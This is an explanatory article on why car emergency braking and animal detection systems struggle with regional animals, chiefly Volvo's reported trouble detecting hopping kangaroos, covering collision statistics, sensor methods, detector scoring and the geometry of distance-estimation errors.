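# Kangaroos, moose and other regional animals that driving systems fail to detect

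## Which animals are hit on which roads, and how cars look for them

Many new cars have automatic emergency braking, which uses a forward-facing camera, often with radar, and software that brakes when it predicts an imminent collision. Engineers designed it mainly for other vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, and some carmakers have since added large animals. Pedestrians look much the same in Stockholm and Sydney, but the animals on the road vary by region. Drivers in rural Sweden have to watch for moose (*Alces alces*, which Europeans call elk; in North America an elk is a different deer), while drivers in rural Australia have to watch for kangaroos, which have a different shape and move differently. The technical manager of Volvo's Australian branch told ABC News (2017) that hopping kangaroos confused an animal detection system that the company had first tested on moose.

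Volvo was selling driver assistance, although ABC's article called the cars driverless. Driver assistance functions warn, brake or steer while a human driver remains responsible. When Volvo Cars began filming kangaroos near Canberra in 2015, one of its engineers stressed that the technology was "not designed to take responsibility away from drivers". In automated driving, the system performs the whole task and no human has to watch the road. Both kinds of system may use the same cameras and radars, but when driver assistance misses a kangaroo, the driver still has a chance (and a duty) to brake.

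### Who hits what

Countries count these collisions differently, so the figures are fairly good evidence of which animal is hit most in each place, but they are a poor guide to which country is most dangerous. In Sweden, volunteer hunters go out after a collision to find the injured animal, and their total appears in *Återrapportering 2025 Vilt och trafik*, a report to the environment agency by the hunters' association, Svenska Jägareförbundet. The Swedish statistics include a collision only if the car strikes the animal, so they leave out a driver who swerves round a moose and hits a tree. Perhaps 15% of wildlife collisions also go unrecorded, according to *Älg och trafik* (Neumann, Ericsson and Seiler, 2019).

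Elsewhere, the usual sources are insurance claims. State Farm's *How likely are you to have an animal collision?* gives one insurer's estimate for the whole United States, and Suncorp Group's *Aussie Drivers on a collision course with wildlife this winter* gives the claims of AAMI, an Australian insurer. Claims are an imprecise measure of collisions. Rodents come second in State Farm's ranking of animals because the company includes damage from rodents that chew wires, according to a footnote in State Farm (2025). The American insurers' data institute has no information on species, but it infers that most of the animals are deer because claims in November, during the deer mating season, run at more than twice the yearly average, as IIHS's *Dip in deer strikes poses a mystery for insurers* (2023) explains. For Spain, Spanish News Today's *From forest to freeway* (2025) reports the Spanish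 Road Traffic Association's count of accidents. It is less clear which species causes the most accidents nationally there, but in Catalonia wild boar caused most of the 107 collisions in alto.ad's *107 Andorran-Plated Vehicles Hit Wild Animals on Catalan Roads in 2025* (2026).

| Region | Animal most often struck | Total | What the total counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Kangaroo | Over 24,000 (2025) | Claims to one insurer | Suncorp Group |
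| Sweden | Roe deer | About 74,600 (2025) | Accidents that volunteer hunters handled | Svenska Jägareförbundet |
| United States | Deer | Over 1.6 million (July 2025 to June 2026) | Estimated claims to all insurers | State Farm |
| Spain | Wild boar, at least in Catalonia | Over 36,000 (2024) | Reported accidents | Spanish News Today |

The moose, then, is not the animal that Swedes hit most. Roe deer make up nearly three-quarters of the total. Moose account for roughly one collision in twelve, about 6,000 a year, but those kill around five people annually, as Augustin (2026), in *Älgolyckorna dubbleras nu i september och oktober*, reports from the insurer Folksam's figures. The number is rising: Gullström (2026), in *Kraftig ökning av viltolyckor*, gives 4,339 moose collisions for the first nine months of 2026, up 24% on the year before and the highest for that period since the series began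 in 2015. (The article's opening line calls them wildlife accidents in general, but its county figures are for moose.)

Vehicles killed 997 moose and 698 red deer in Norway in 2025–26, according to Statistics Norway's *Non-harvest mortality of cervids*. Medical Xpress (2019) reports that drivers in northern New England hit more than 500 moose a year, in addition to deer. In Saudi Arabia, the large animal on the road is the camel.

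### Why the Australian totals disagree

Volvo's 2015 announcement reported over 20,000 kangaroo strikes a year, while ABC's 2017 article about Volvo and kangaroos reported more than 16,000. Both credited the motorists' association NRMA, but neither gave a year or a method for the figure, so it is unclear whether collisions fell, the definition changed, or someone used an older number.

Both look too low for today. AAMI's 24,000 animal claims in 2025, more than 80% of them for kangaroos, include over 19,000 kangaroo collisions. The notes to AAMI's *Regional roads prove to be hotspots for wildlife crashes* (2025) explain that its data cover only the brands of its parent, Suncorp Group, and only animals that staff could identify. NRMA Insurance, which is not a Suncorp brand, took more than 15,000 animal claims in 2025, and 84% of them, or about 12,600, were for kangaroos, WhichCar reported.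 Together, the two insurers received claims for around 32,000 kangaroo collisions in a year. Insurance Business' *Animal collisions push up insurance claims across Australia* also reports over 5,190 animal claims to RAC in Western Australia in 2024 and more than 2,100 kangaroo claims to RAA in South Australia over about a year. None of these figures include collisions that drivers didn't claim for.

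Insurance claims for animal collisions have also grown. AAMI analysed just over 17,000 for 2022, according to Suncorp Group's *Aussie drivers’ admit to risky tactics to avoid wildlife collisions*. NRMA Insurance had 12,880 in 2023, according to CollisionWeek's *Australia’s NRMA Insurance Reports 15,000 Animal Collisions in 2025, a 21% Increase* (2026). Some of the growth could come from insurers gaining customers.

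Estimates of kangaroos' share of animal collisions may differ partly because of how species are grouped. AAMI's figure of more than 80% and NRMA Insurance's 84%, both for 2025, leave out wallabies, which Suncorp Group and WhichCar list separately. Counting wallabies as kangaroos gives a higher share. The figure of nine in ten also comes from AAMI, which analysed around 19,000 animal collisions in 2016. SiliconANGLE's *Volvo’s self-driving car technology meets formidable foe in Australia’s kangaroo* (2017) misreported this as almost 90% of all Australian road accidents. That is far too high, because animal collisions rank sixth among crash types in the NRMA Insurance data, well behind rear-end collisions.

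Official figures are far smaller again. The New South Wales transport department linked 1,250 crashes and 26 deaths on country roads to animals between 2016 and 2025, Pureprofile reported. That is 125 crashes a year, while AAMI and its sister brands received 7,126 claims in the state in 2024–25. The department presumably records mostly serious crashes.

### What the animal's shape does to the crash

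The animals that drivers hit most often aren't necessarily the most dangerous to them. In Maine between 2003 and 2017, people died in 0.37% of 7,035 collisions with moose and in 0.02% of 50,281 collisions with deer. NEJM Journal Watch reported that the odds of death were 13 times higher with a moose after researchers controlled for speed. Niemi, Rolandsen and colleagues note in *Temporal patterns of moose-vehicle collisions with and without personal injuries* that collisions with the smaller deer usually damage only the vehicle.

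The reason is mostly the moose's height. A typical adult's belly is about a metre above the road and its centre of gravity is at about 1.35 m, higher than the bonnet of an ordinary car. The bumper knocks its legs out from under it, and several hundred kilograms of animal hit the windscreen and the front edge of the roof. The car's strong front end, which engineers design to crumple, absorbs little of the impact. *Fatal Car to Moose Collisions*, by Ydenius, Kullgren and colleagues, puts the typical change in the car's speed at only 8–15 km/h, even in fast collisions, so the airbags are unlikely to fire.

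Sweden had 47 deaths of this kind from 2005 to 2016. The animal crushed the roof downwards in about 90% of cases and tore it in about 70%. In about a quarter, the animal ended up partly or wholly inside the car. The impact barely slows the car, so in 32 of the 47 cases it went on to leave the road and hit something else.

Ydenius and colleagues also ran five cars into a dummy moose at 70 km/h. The gap left between the driver's head and the beam above the windscreen ranged from 2 cm to 26 cm, and was largest in an SUV with an upright windscreen. They concluded that people can survive hitting a moose at that speed. *Large animal crashes* (Jakobsson, Lindman and colleagues at Volvo, 2015) found in similar tests that the same beam and the pillars beside the windscreen matter most, and that a faster impact pushes them further in. A limitation of all such tests is that the dummy, a stack of rubber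 discs, tends to roll over the car. Popular Science's *Volvo XC60 crashes into a 793-pound moose dummy* describes it spinning through the air and landing behind the car. Real moose are softer and sometimes come through the windscreen, although the real cases here were all fatal and many happened at higher speeds.

Kangaroos are smaller than moose, and more of the animal hits the bumper, grille and bonnet. Injuries to people are usually mild, as with deer, and the damage is mainly to the car. AAMI wrote off 18% of the vehicles in its 2024–25 claims. Much of the danger to people comes from swerving, which can send the car into a tree or another vehicle. One in five Australians in AAMI's survey said they would swerve. Camels are more like moose, because they fall on the roof and injure people's heads and necks.

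The purpose of braking differs somewhat by animal. With a moose, slowing from 100 km/h to below 70 may save a life even if the car still hits it.

### From sensor to brake

In a typical fatal collision in the Swedish data, a moose walks out of the forest from the right, at night, towards a straight road where a car is doing roughly 90 km/h. About 90% of the deaths happened in darkness or twilight. The moose came from the right in about two-thirds of them, and in more than 85% investigators found no sign that the driver had braked.

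Moose detection generally relies on the same sensors as pedestrian detection. An ordinary camera measures how much light arrives from each direction, so when there is light, it shows the moose's direction accurately and in enough detail to tell it from a horse. It doesn't measure distance, so software has to infer it. Flat-ground ranging uses the point where the hooves appear to touch the road and relies on the road being level. Apparent-size ranging uses how big the animal looks and relies on an assumption about its real size. Software can also estimate distance by comparing the views from a pair of cameras.

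Radar sends out radio waves and times the echo, so it measures distance directly, and the shift in the echo's frequency gives the speed at which car and moose are closing. It captures shape poorly, so the system has to guess what the object is. Lidar times pulses of laser light sent in many directions, which produces a three-dimensional outline, but the outline of a distant animal is sparse because few points land on it. A thermal camera measures the infrared radiation that warm bodies give off, so it doesn't need headlights. As with an ordinary camera, distance has to be inferred from the image, and the resolution tends to be low. *Endangered Alert* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2024) describes a roadside system that warns drivers of cassowaries (large flightless birds of northern Queensland), using 5.4-megapixel colour cameras and, for the night, a thermal camera of about 0.3 megapixels.

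Each type of sensor has limitations, so carmakers combine them, which is called sensor fusion. In the system Volvo described in 2015, a radar in the grille scanned for moving objects, and a camera in the windscreen helped determine their direction.

In *detection*, software marks a region of the image, usually a rectangle, that seems to contain something of interest. *Classification* then assigns that region to an object class, a category such as "pedestrian" or "animal" that engineers have trained the detector to report. Modern detectors mostly do both in one pass. The detector can only report categories on its class list. If the list has no suitable class for a moose, the software may give the moose a wrong label or none, though the radar may still register an unnamed object. A wrong label can still be useful, and IIHS thinks braking systems for pedestrians may already prevent some animal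 strikes.

Next, the system estimates *distance*, using radar or lidar if they have detected the animal and the image if they have not. *Tracking* then links the detections in successive images into one moving object and predicts where it will be. Ydenius and colleagues cite a test in which Volvo's pedestrian system slowed the car if the pedestrian moved smoothly and predictably. Kangaroos move more erratically. For the *braking decision*, the software compares the predicted paths, estimates the time to collision, warns the driver, and brakes if the driver does not.

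Ydenius and colleagues assumed a sensor with a range of 60 m and a moose moving at 15 km/h. A car at 90 km/h covers 60 m in 2.4 seconds, while the moose moves 10 m, so the sensor has to detect the moose when it is still well off to the side. Trees may block the view. In 34 of the 47 cases, the unobstructed side view was 5 m or more. Volvo put human reaction time at 1.2 seconds, during which the car covers half of the 60 m, and its computer's reaction time at 0.05 seconds, during which the car covers a little over 1 m.

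One second of hard braking on a dry road, at 0.9 times the acceleration of gravity, then slows the car by about 32 km/h, from 90 to 58 km/h, before it hits the moose. On snow, at 0.35 times the acceleration of gravity, the car slows by only 12 km/h and hits the moose at 78 km/h. Ydenius and colleagues did this calculation for each real crash and estimated that automatic braking could have saved 18 of the 47 people. They had to assume that the sensor works in the dark, because most of those people died at night. But they said that pure night vision was beyond the pedestrian technology of the time.

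### How researchers score a detector

Researchers usually test the detection step on its own, using pictures in which people have marked the animals. *Recall* is the share of the animals that the detector finds, and *precision* is the share of its detections that are real animals.

Suppose the test pictures contain five kangaroos and the detector returns five rectangles. Three are around kangaroos, with confidence scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60. The other two are around a tree stump (0.70) and a letterbox (0.40). With a cut-off of 0.5, three of the four remaining rectangles are right, so precision is 75%. The detector has found three of the five kangaroos, so recall is 60%. Raising the cut-off to 0.8 increases precision to 100% but reduces recall to 40%.

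*Average precision* doesn't depend on a single cut-off. To calculate it, we go down the list from the most confident detection and note the precision each time a real kangaroo appears (1/1, 2/2, 3/4). We count zero for the two kangaroos that never appear, then divide the total by five: (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 55%. Mean average precision averages this figure over several classes. Li and colleagues used a common rule to decide whether a detector's rectangle is in the right place, which is that its overlap with the true rectangle must be at least half of the area the two cover together.

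A function that brakes hard at highway speed needs high precision, which is difficult to achieve when the animals are rare. Li and colleagues recorded over 60,000 vehicles but only 17 cassowaries in an average week. A detector that mistook one vehicle in a thousand for a cassowary would raise about 60 false alarms a week, so even if it found every bird, its precision would be only 22%.

A score for a broad class can also hide a detector's failure on one species. If a test set contains 95 deer and 5 kangaroos under the single label "animal", a detector that finds every deer and no kangaroo has a recall of 95%. If it also raises no false alarms, its average precision is 95% too.

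## What Volvo reported about kangaroos, and what followed

Volvo does not appear to have published recall or any other score for its kangaroo detection. The public record consists of press releases, interviews and owner's manuals. Nearly all later coverage is based on a few sentences that David Pickett, technical manager of Volvo's Australian branch, gave to ABC News in June 2017. His comments are easier to judge alongside earlier statements by Volvo's engineers, one of whom had foreseen trouble with jumping about two years before the company went to film kangaroos.

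### Before the filming

Volvo built its animal system on the pedestrian braking it had introduced in 2010. In a 2011 press release, *Volvo Car Corporation develops technology to avoid collisions with wild animals*, the company described an evening at a safari park, where a team filmed moose, red deer and fallow deer while driving very slowly along a trail baited with fodder. Animals that come to eat mostly stand or walk, so the film probably showed few running moose, though Volvo may have collected other footage later. The team wanted the first version to respond to animals that could injure people in the car, such as moose, deer and reindeer.

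Kangaroos came up once Volvo's managers began talking to Australian journalists. According to GoAuto's *Volvo readying roo recognition* (2013), Håkan Abrahamsson, who was visiting Adelaide for a car launch, thought the system would only need calibrating. Engineers would map what the animals look like, and it would then "of course" be able to detect kangaroos, he said. The system was still a prototype, and its infrared night camera could detect animals up to 30 m away, a distance a car covers in just over a second at 100 km/h.

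Martin Magnusson, the senior safety engineer who later spoke for the kangaroo research, was more cautious. In CarAdvice's *Volvo Animal Detection*, an undated article evidently from 2013, he said the first version would concentrate on moose, cows and other large animals because they cause the worst injuries. Kangaroos would come in a later version, and he considered them one of his team's hardest challenges. Pedestrians "keep on the surface", he said, but the image processing has to allow for kangaroos jumping. He also wanted the system to learn the kangaroo's shape, and perhaps that of its young, so someone would have to go to Australia to collect the data.

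CarAdvice's reporter asked whether it was inefficient to program the system for potentially dozens of animals. Magnusson answered that Volvo did it to avoid false alarms. Before a car brakes hard for a pedestrian, it must identify the object as a pedestrian and not a ball or a flying plastic bag. A system that brakes only for things it has recognised may therefore not brake for a kangaroo that it can't match to anything, even when the radar has registered an object in the road.

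Magnusson said Volvo had also considered infrared cameras that detect heat, but had ruled them out because of their cost and lower accuracy in heavy rain. That left an ordinary camera, which needs the headlights to detect an animal at night.

### A week at Tidbinbilla

Volvo Cars announced the Australian work at the end of October 2015. The press release, which had "first ever Australian tests" in its title, mostly described filming. A team of safety experts had travelled that week to Tidbinbilla Nature Reserve, near Canberra, to film kangaroos and study how they behave beside roads. Volvo said it would use the data to develop a version of its radar-and-camera system for kangaroos. It did not say how many animals the team filmed, at what distance or in what light, and did not mention a car braking for one.

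Magnusson said in the same release that pedestrian detection was aimed at city driving, while the kangaroo research focused on highway speeds. He added that kangaroos are smaller and more erratic than the moose, reindeer and cows Volvo had studied in Sweden, so he wanted to calibrate the technology on real kangaroos in their natural environment. He was confident that his team could refine it.

In October 2015, Volvo still had to build kangaroo detection, but its American publicity soon gave a different impression. In *Man or Moose?* (Schmitz, 2016), Jim Nichols, a communications manager at Volvo, described the animal detection about to appear on the S90 saloon. He said that the camera identified objects using a database of thousands of images, and that Volvo had adapted the system to each market. In the United States it was primarily for deer and elk (here the North American deer), and "in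 Australia, it's kangaroo". Government Technology's *Question of the day for 01312017* (2017) repeated this the following January.

Less than five months later, Pickett told ABC that kangaroos were still a problem. Nichols may have been describing the plan as though Volvo had already carried it out, since the two accounts are otherwise hard to reconcile. Pickett's is more believable because he was responsible for technical matters in Australia and had little to gain from admitting a fault. Still, the conflict is a good reason not to rely too heavily on any one Volvo employee's description of what the system could do.

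### Pickett's two problems

ABC published its report on 24 June 2017. Pickett said the difficulty was judging the distance of a kangaroo in mid-flight, because "when it's in the air it actually looks like it's further away". When it landed, it looked closer again.

Pickett's other problem was recognition. In *Volvo's driverless-car engineers face a kangaroo conundrum*, Mogg paraphrased him as saying that a kangaroo makes distinctly different shapes when it is sitting, standing and moving. According to The Week's *Driverless car technology is being thwarted by kangaroos*, he thought that Volvo first needed to "start identifying the roo". Most of the coverage led with the hop. But recognition is arguably the more basic problem for a system that brakes only for recognised objects, because it may not brake for an unrecognised one even when it measures the distance accurately.

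ABC's article also said that the cars use the ground as a reference point, so they can't determine how far away a hopping kangaroo is. This was the reporter's sentence, not part of Pickett's quotation. Entrepreneur kept the two separate, but Carlist.my's *Kangaroos Confuse Volvo’s Animal Detection Software* put both inside one pair of quotation marks, so Pickett seemed to have described how the software works. He may well have told the reporter something similar, and the explanation fits Magnusson's earlier remark about pedestrians staying on the surface. But the reporter's summary leaves out the radar, which measures distance without using the ground as a reference.

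Pickett's account is fairly good evidence that by mid-2017 Volvo had tried its software on kangaroos, or on film of them, and was unhappy with the results. "We've noticed" is how people talk about something that they or their colleagues have observed, and companies don't often volunteer defects that their products don't have. Magnusson's comments from 2013 help a little too, because they show that the idea didn't start with Pickett. (They could also have led Volvo's staff to blame the hop for errors that had some other cause.)

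Pickett's account is much weaker evidence about anything more specific. He gave no number of trials and no share of kangaroos missed. Nobody outside Volvo can tell whether the estimated distance was wrong by one metre or by thirty, whether the errors appeared in a moving car or when engineers replayed the film, or whether the car would have braked in time anyway. Volvo does most of its product development in Gothenburg, so Pickett may have been passing on a simplified version of what the engineers there found. He also didn't compare kangaroos with other animals moving at the same speed, so it isn't clear whether the problem was their hopping or their speed.

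### How the story changed as it spread

BBC News and The Guardian took the story to an international audience, The Guardian on 1 July. BBC News' *Volvo's driverless cars 'confused' by kangaroos* opened with Volvo's "self-driving technology" struggling to identify kangaroos. The next sentence named the technology as the Large Animal Detection of the 2017 S90 and XC90, and the article later reported that Volvo was still using its film to create a system that could detect kangaroos. Large Animal Detection was a driver assistance function, but someone who read only the headline would have thought that a finished driverless car had failed a test.

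The confusion got worse in the retelling. Auto Connected Car's *Self-driving Volvos Out-Smarted by Kangaroos* (2017) referred to "self-driving City Safety tech", although City Safety is Volvo's name for its collision warning and braking functions. The Truth About Cars' *Defiant Kangaroos Stand Firmly in Path of Soulless, Self-Driving Future* (2017) described kangaroos as the largest hurdle to driverless vehicles, at least in places that have marsupials. In World Economic Forum's *Kangaroos are confusing self-driving cars*, moose collisions became the reason why Volvo had put animal detection into the design of its driverless cars. One exception was the South African magazine Leisure Wheels, which correctly called it an active safety feature. (The magazine also assumed that the system would recognise wildebeest and kudu, for which it had no evidence.)

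Volvo is partly to blame for this. Pickett said in the interview that the kangaroo problem would not delay the arrival of driverless cars in Australia. Kevin McCann, the managing director of Volvo's Australian branch, told The Guardian that "a driverless car does not yet exist" and that recognising kangaroos was part of developing one, as SiliconANGLE reported. Volvo also planned to have 100 autonomous cars in use by 2017, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Will Driverless Cars Mean Less Roadkill?*. Pickett's observations concerned software that Volvo had developed for cars with drivers, and they aren't evidence of how an automated car with different sensors would perform. But a journalist could reasonably conclude that a weakness in one system would matter for the other, since both need to detect animals.

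Later reports also made the fault sound worse than Pickett had. He had described unstable distances and changing outlines, which are compatible with a system that detects some kangaroos some of the time. Gilboy (2017), in *Volvo's Self-Driving Cars Can't Understand Kangaroos*, wrote that the car couldn't make sense of them at all. He added that a hopping kangaroo seems to approach and retreat rapidly, and that moose had not exposed the weakness of a "two-dimensional model" because they stay level with the road. This is a sensible extension of ABC's explanation, but it goes well beyond Pickett's quoted words. SiliconANGLE wrote that the system had no problems with deer or caribou, which is hard to reconcile with the long list of exceptions in Volvo's own manuals.

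The World Economic Forum reported that Volvo still lacked a reliable method after studying kangaroos at Tidbinbilla for 18 months, and The Week reported that the company had spent 18 months in Australia teaching its software. Volvo had announced a week of research, and roughly 18 months had passed since then. It is unknown how much of that time the engineers spent on kangaroos.

In 2021, the insurer Allianz gave a different explanation. Its article *The future is autonomous* said that Volvo brought two models to Tidbinbilla in 2017, and that these "self-driving vehicles" had trouble detecting kangaroos because the animals change direction suddenly. The article then quoted Pickett on a different problem, judging a kangaroo's distance while it is in mid-air. It later presented the tests as evidence that cars can detect and classify objects but can't yet make the complicated decisions that a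 bounding kangaroo requires.

Allianz's version has some basis, because Magnusson did call kangaroos unpredictable in 2015. But the distinction matters to engineers because each problem affects a different task. Sudden turns make it harder to predict where the animal will be, a changing outline makes the animal harder to classify, and hopping may distort the distance estimate. Better training pictures would help with the outline but not with the turns.

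VASA's *KANGAROO CONFUSION BLIGHTS SELF-DRIVING CARS* (2018) reported the story to the Australian motor trade when it was almost a year old, and the source was still the ABC interview. The articles add very little evidence to what Pickett said, although their number makes the finding look well established.

### What the owner's manual excludes

The owner's manual is the closest thing to a public specification. Volvo Cars' *Detection of obstacles with assistance at risk of collision*, from the Australian manual for the S90, gives the elk (moose) and the horse as examples of large animals and does not mention kangaroos. To work well, the camera and radar need a clear view of the body's outline directly from the side and a normal pattern of movement for the animal. The accompanying picture shows animals that are "standing still or walking slowly".

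Volvo then warns that the function can't detect all large animals in all situations. Its examples are animals that are partly hidden, face towards or away from the car, run or move quickly, or stand out poorly against the background. It also lists small animals such as cats and dogs. The function works in the dark if the headlights illuminate the animal.

Volvo Cars' *Detecting obstacles with City Safety*, from the Canadian manual, gives nearly the same conditions as the Australian manual but uses "moose" instead of "elk". The XC90 manual on ManualsLib also gives nearly the same conditions. On Polestar's website, the manual for the Polestar 2, an electric car from a sister brand of Volvo, also uses the elk and the horse as examples. Volvo's publicity was consistent with the manuals. Volvo Cars' *Exterior Large Animal Detection Volvo S90 1*, a caption for a press picture, limited the function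 to large animals standing on the road or crossing it slowly, side-on to the car.

By this wording, Volvo's function would also miss a running moose. Ydenius and colleagues assumed a moose moving at 15 km/h, much faster than a slow walk, when they estimated how many lives automatic braking could save. If Volvo's function misses animals moving that fast, it would save fewer lives than they estimated.

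Volvo's exceptions for pedestrians cover people who are partly hidden, shorter than 80 cm, carrying large objects, or wearing clothes that disguise their shape, but not people who are running. The company seems to have had more trouble with fast animals than with fast people, or at least was less willing to vouch for the result. This may be because it had less film of animals running. If the evening at the safari park was typical, engineers had plenty of film of moose walking and eating, but little of them bolting across a road.

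Another possible reason is that running animals give the car less time to brake. The ecologist Fraser Shilling, who directs a roadkill monitoring programme in California, asked Smithsonian magazine whether a perfect detector would matter if the animal sprints out too late for the car to stop. Animals' movements are also hard to predict. Erik Coelingh, a senior technical leader at Volvo, told the magazine that software could make only a rough prediction from a moose's current position and speed. If the moose was standing still, the software had to assume that it would stay there until it moved. Coelingh was talking about automated cars, but the same difficulty applies to automatic braking in a car driven by a person.

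The manual's warnings are not test results. Carmakers write warnings partly to protect themselves, so a function may often detect a running moose even though its maker won't promise it. The wording is also rather loose. Volvo first warns that the function can't detect every animal in every situation, which implies that it might detect some running animals, but then lists running animals among those that it "cannot see".

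Even so, the conditions help to clarify what Pickett may have been describing. A moose that walks across the road in good light, side-on to the car, meets all of them. A running moose fails the condition on speed. A kangaroo that stands still beside the road, also side-on, meets the conditions on speed and viewpoint, so if the system misses it, the likely cause is its shape (or perhaps its size, since Volvo gives no minimum for animals). A hopping kangaroo has the same unfamiliar shape and also moves quickly. Volvo doesn't define "normal" movement, and hopping is normal for a kangaroo, but that would help only if engineers had designed the system to recognise how kangaroos move.

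The system's published limits therefore already excluded a kangaroo hopping across a highway, regardless of its height above the road. To show that the hopping itself caused the problem, Volvo would have had to compare hopping kangaroos with moose running at a similar speed, and to separate the animals the software failed to recognise from those it recognised but placed at the wrong distance. If the company did this, it doesn't seem to have published the results.

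### After 2017

McCann expected Volvo to solve the problem by 2020, according to SiliconANGLE's summary of his interview with The Guardian. The summary doesn't quote him on the date, so it is hard to know how firm he was. Volvo also had a goal that by 2020 nobody would be killed or seriously injured in one of its new cars, and in 2015 McCann had described the kangaroo research as part of that effort. The date may have come from that goal rather than from an engineer's estimate.

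Volvo does not appear to have announced since then that it solved the problem or gave up. The driverless car McCann had in mind is also late. In publicity for the EX90, an electric SUV unveiled after 2020, Volvo Cars still described unsupervised driving as something it would introduce gradually.

The documents suggest that Volvo offered large-animal detection in Australia. The Australian S90 manual includes the passage on large animals. On Volvo's Australian website, *Feature highlights* advertises the XC60 as able to detect "large animals" by day or night, although a general notice at the foot of the page warns that some features may not be available in Australia. Some Volvo manuals also carry a footnote that reads "This function is not available on all markets". In the XC90 manual on ManualsLib, the footnote is attached to the name City Safety, which also covers braking for cars, cyclists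 and pedestrians, so it does not show that Volvo withheld animal detection from countries with different large animals.

The advertisement refers to "large animals" without naming a species, and Australian buyers who read it will probably think of kangaroos. They would have to open a manual to find that Volvo's examples are moose and horses.

The newer manual for the EX90 is vaguer. Volvo Cars' *Detection of surroundings and traffic* no longer mentions moose or horses, and no longer excludes running animals outright. It lists the "size and speed of animals" among many factors that can prevent accurate identification, along with objects that move or accelerate particularly fast and obstacles at an angle that gives them "an unknown silhouette". A kangaroo that is sitting up or in the middle of a hop could still present such a silhouette. The manual also describes lidar, which would measure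 the distance to a kangaroo directly, whether or not it was touching the ground. The technology may have improved since the S90, but Volvo has also rewritten the whole text in more general terms, so the change in wording alone doesn't show whether the car is better at detecting animals.

On 26 August 2026, Volvo Cars announced a Large Animal Alert for the EX60, EX90 and ES90. When one car detects a large animal on or near the road, it shares the location, and drivers approaching the spot get a warning so they can slow down before the animal is in view, for instance on a winding road or in bad weather. Volvo can also pass the data to other makes of car and to national traffic centres through a European data-sharing scheme. More than a million Volvos already use the company's connected safety features, which include older alerts for slippery roads and hazard lights.

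The alert still depends on the first car recognising the animal with its own sensors, so if that car misses a kangaroo, the drivers behind it get no warning. Autocar's *New Volvos now able to warn other cars of animals, cyclists* gives deer and sheep as examples. If Autocar is right, the system now covers animals much smaller than a moose, which would be encouraging for detecting an animal of a kangaroo's size. But a sheep walks on four legs with its back roughly level, so its inclusion is little evidence of how the software would handle a hop. Even if the first car detects a kangaroo, the next Volvo on a remote Australian road may be an hour behind, by which time the animal will have moved.

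Volvo's announcement limits the new alerts to Europe, the United States and Canada. Volvo also posted the news on its Australian website in *New intelligent safety features for Volvo EX60, EX90 and ES90*, which uses a moose as its example of a hazard. It is unclear whether Australian cars will get the alerts.

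## Why a hopping animal upsets an estimate of distance

ABC's reporter wrote that the cars use the ground as a reference point, which is a fair description of flat-ground ranging. This method makes a hopping animal look further away than it is, by an amount that depends on how high its feet are off the ground. Whether the error matters depends on how else the car measures distance, and Volvo's cars had radar.

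### Distance from the feet

Suppose a camera is at height h above a level road, and an animal's feet touch the road at distance D. The line of sight from the camera to the feet drops by h over the distance D. Inside the camera, the same line forms a small triangle of the same shape. One side is the focal length f, which engineers express in pixels, and the other is y, the number of pixels between the horizon and the feet in the image. The triangles are similar, so y/f = h/D, which gives:

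D = f·h / y

The camera's height and focal length don't change, so to estimate distance the software only has to find where the object meets the road and count the pixels from there up to the horizon. *Estimating distance to an object using a sequence of images* (Stein, Ferencz and Avni, 2007), a patent application from the driver assistance company Mobileye, describes this method for the car in front, measuring to the bottom edge of its image.

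If the animal's feet are at height z above the road, the line of sight drops by only h − z, and y shrinks to f·(h − z)/D. Software that still assumes contact with the road puts this smaller y into the same formula and gets:

estimated distance = D·h / (h − z)

If a camera is 1.4 m above the road and a kangaroo 40 m away is in mid-hop with its feet 0.5 m off the ground, the kangaroo appears to be 40 × 1.4/0.9 = 62 m away. That is the distance at which the line of sight through its feet meets the road.

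The car also moves during the hop, covering 5.6 m in 0.2 seconds at 100 km/h. If the kangaroo takes off at 40 m and its feet rise to 0.5 m in that time, the true distance falls to 34 m while the estimate rises to 54 m. The car is closing on the animal at 28 m/s, but the animal seems to be receding at 68 m/s, or about 240 km/h. When it lands, the estimate drops back to the true distance, completing the pattern Pickett described.

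If an animal seems to be moving away, the software may delay braking because a collision seems unlikely. Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h and can brake at 8 m/s². If it starts braking 40 m from a kangaroo, it hits the animal at about 41 km/h. If braking starts half a second later, the car has travelled another 14 m and hits the kangaroo at 68 km/h, with 2.7 times the energy.

Early systems may have had less time to spare than this. Coelingh, Eidehall and Bengtsson (2010), in *Collision Warning with Full Auto Brake and Pedestrian Detection*, reported that Volvo's pedestrian function could reduce impact speed by 35 km/h, while a Volvo Cars press release from the same year gave a figure of up to 25 km/h. Slowing by 25 km/h at 8 m/s² takes just under 0.9 seconds, so a half-second delay would use up more than half of the braking time.

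### How high a kangaroo hops

A kangaroo hopping steadily over level ground probably rises less than half a metre. Kram and Dawson (1998), in *Energetics and biomechanics of locomotion by red kangaroos (Macropus rufus)*, filmed three females hopping at 4.3–9.7 m/s (roughly 15–35 km/h) and measured how long the feet stayed on the ground and what fraction of each hop this was. Their fitted curves imply about 0.3 seconds in the air per hop at all these speeds. A body in free flight for a time t rises by g·t²/8, where g is the acceleration of gravity, so 0.3 seconds gives a rise of about 11 cm.

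A second set of measurements gives nearly the same result. Cavagna and Legramandi (2009), in *The bounce of the body in hopping, running and trotting*, analysed 31 recordings of two kangaroos on a platform that measures force. The animals made 2.19 hops a second and spent about 0.18 seconds of each hop braking and pushing off. That leaves 0.27 seconds in the air, which corresponds to a rise of about 9 cm.

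These figures are for the body's centre of mass, and flat-ground ranging depends on the feet. A kangaroo folds its legs in flight, so its feet may rise well above 10 cm, but neither paper gives their clearance. The worked example is still rather generous. In 0.2 seconds of free flight, a body can rise by at most 20 cm, so the legs would have to fold by another 30 cm. (A kangaroo jumping a roadside fence is a different matter.)

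The table shows the estimate for several heights, first with the car stopped and then at 100 km/h. In the moving case, the kangaroo takes off 40 m from the car and reaches the top of its hop 0.15 seconds later, when the true distance is 36 m.

| Height of the feet | Estimate, car standing still 40 m away | Estimate at the top of the hop, car moving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 43 m | 39 m |
| 0.2 m | 47 m | 42 m |
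| 0.3 m | 51 m | 46 m |
| 0.5 m | 62 m | 56 m |

The animal seems to recede if its feet rise by more than h·v·t/D, where v is the car's speed and t is the time since take-off. Here that is about 15 cm, which seems quite possible once the legs fold. At 80 m, it is about 7 cm.

Even a 10 cm hop could make the animal seem to approach at about 34 km/h instead of 100. Software that divided the estimated distance by this speed would predict a collision in about 4 seconds, when the true figure is 1.3 seconds. Well-designed software wouldn't calculate speed from two measurements 0.15 seconds apart, but averaging over a longer period takes time.

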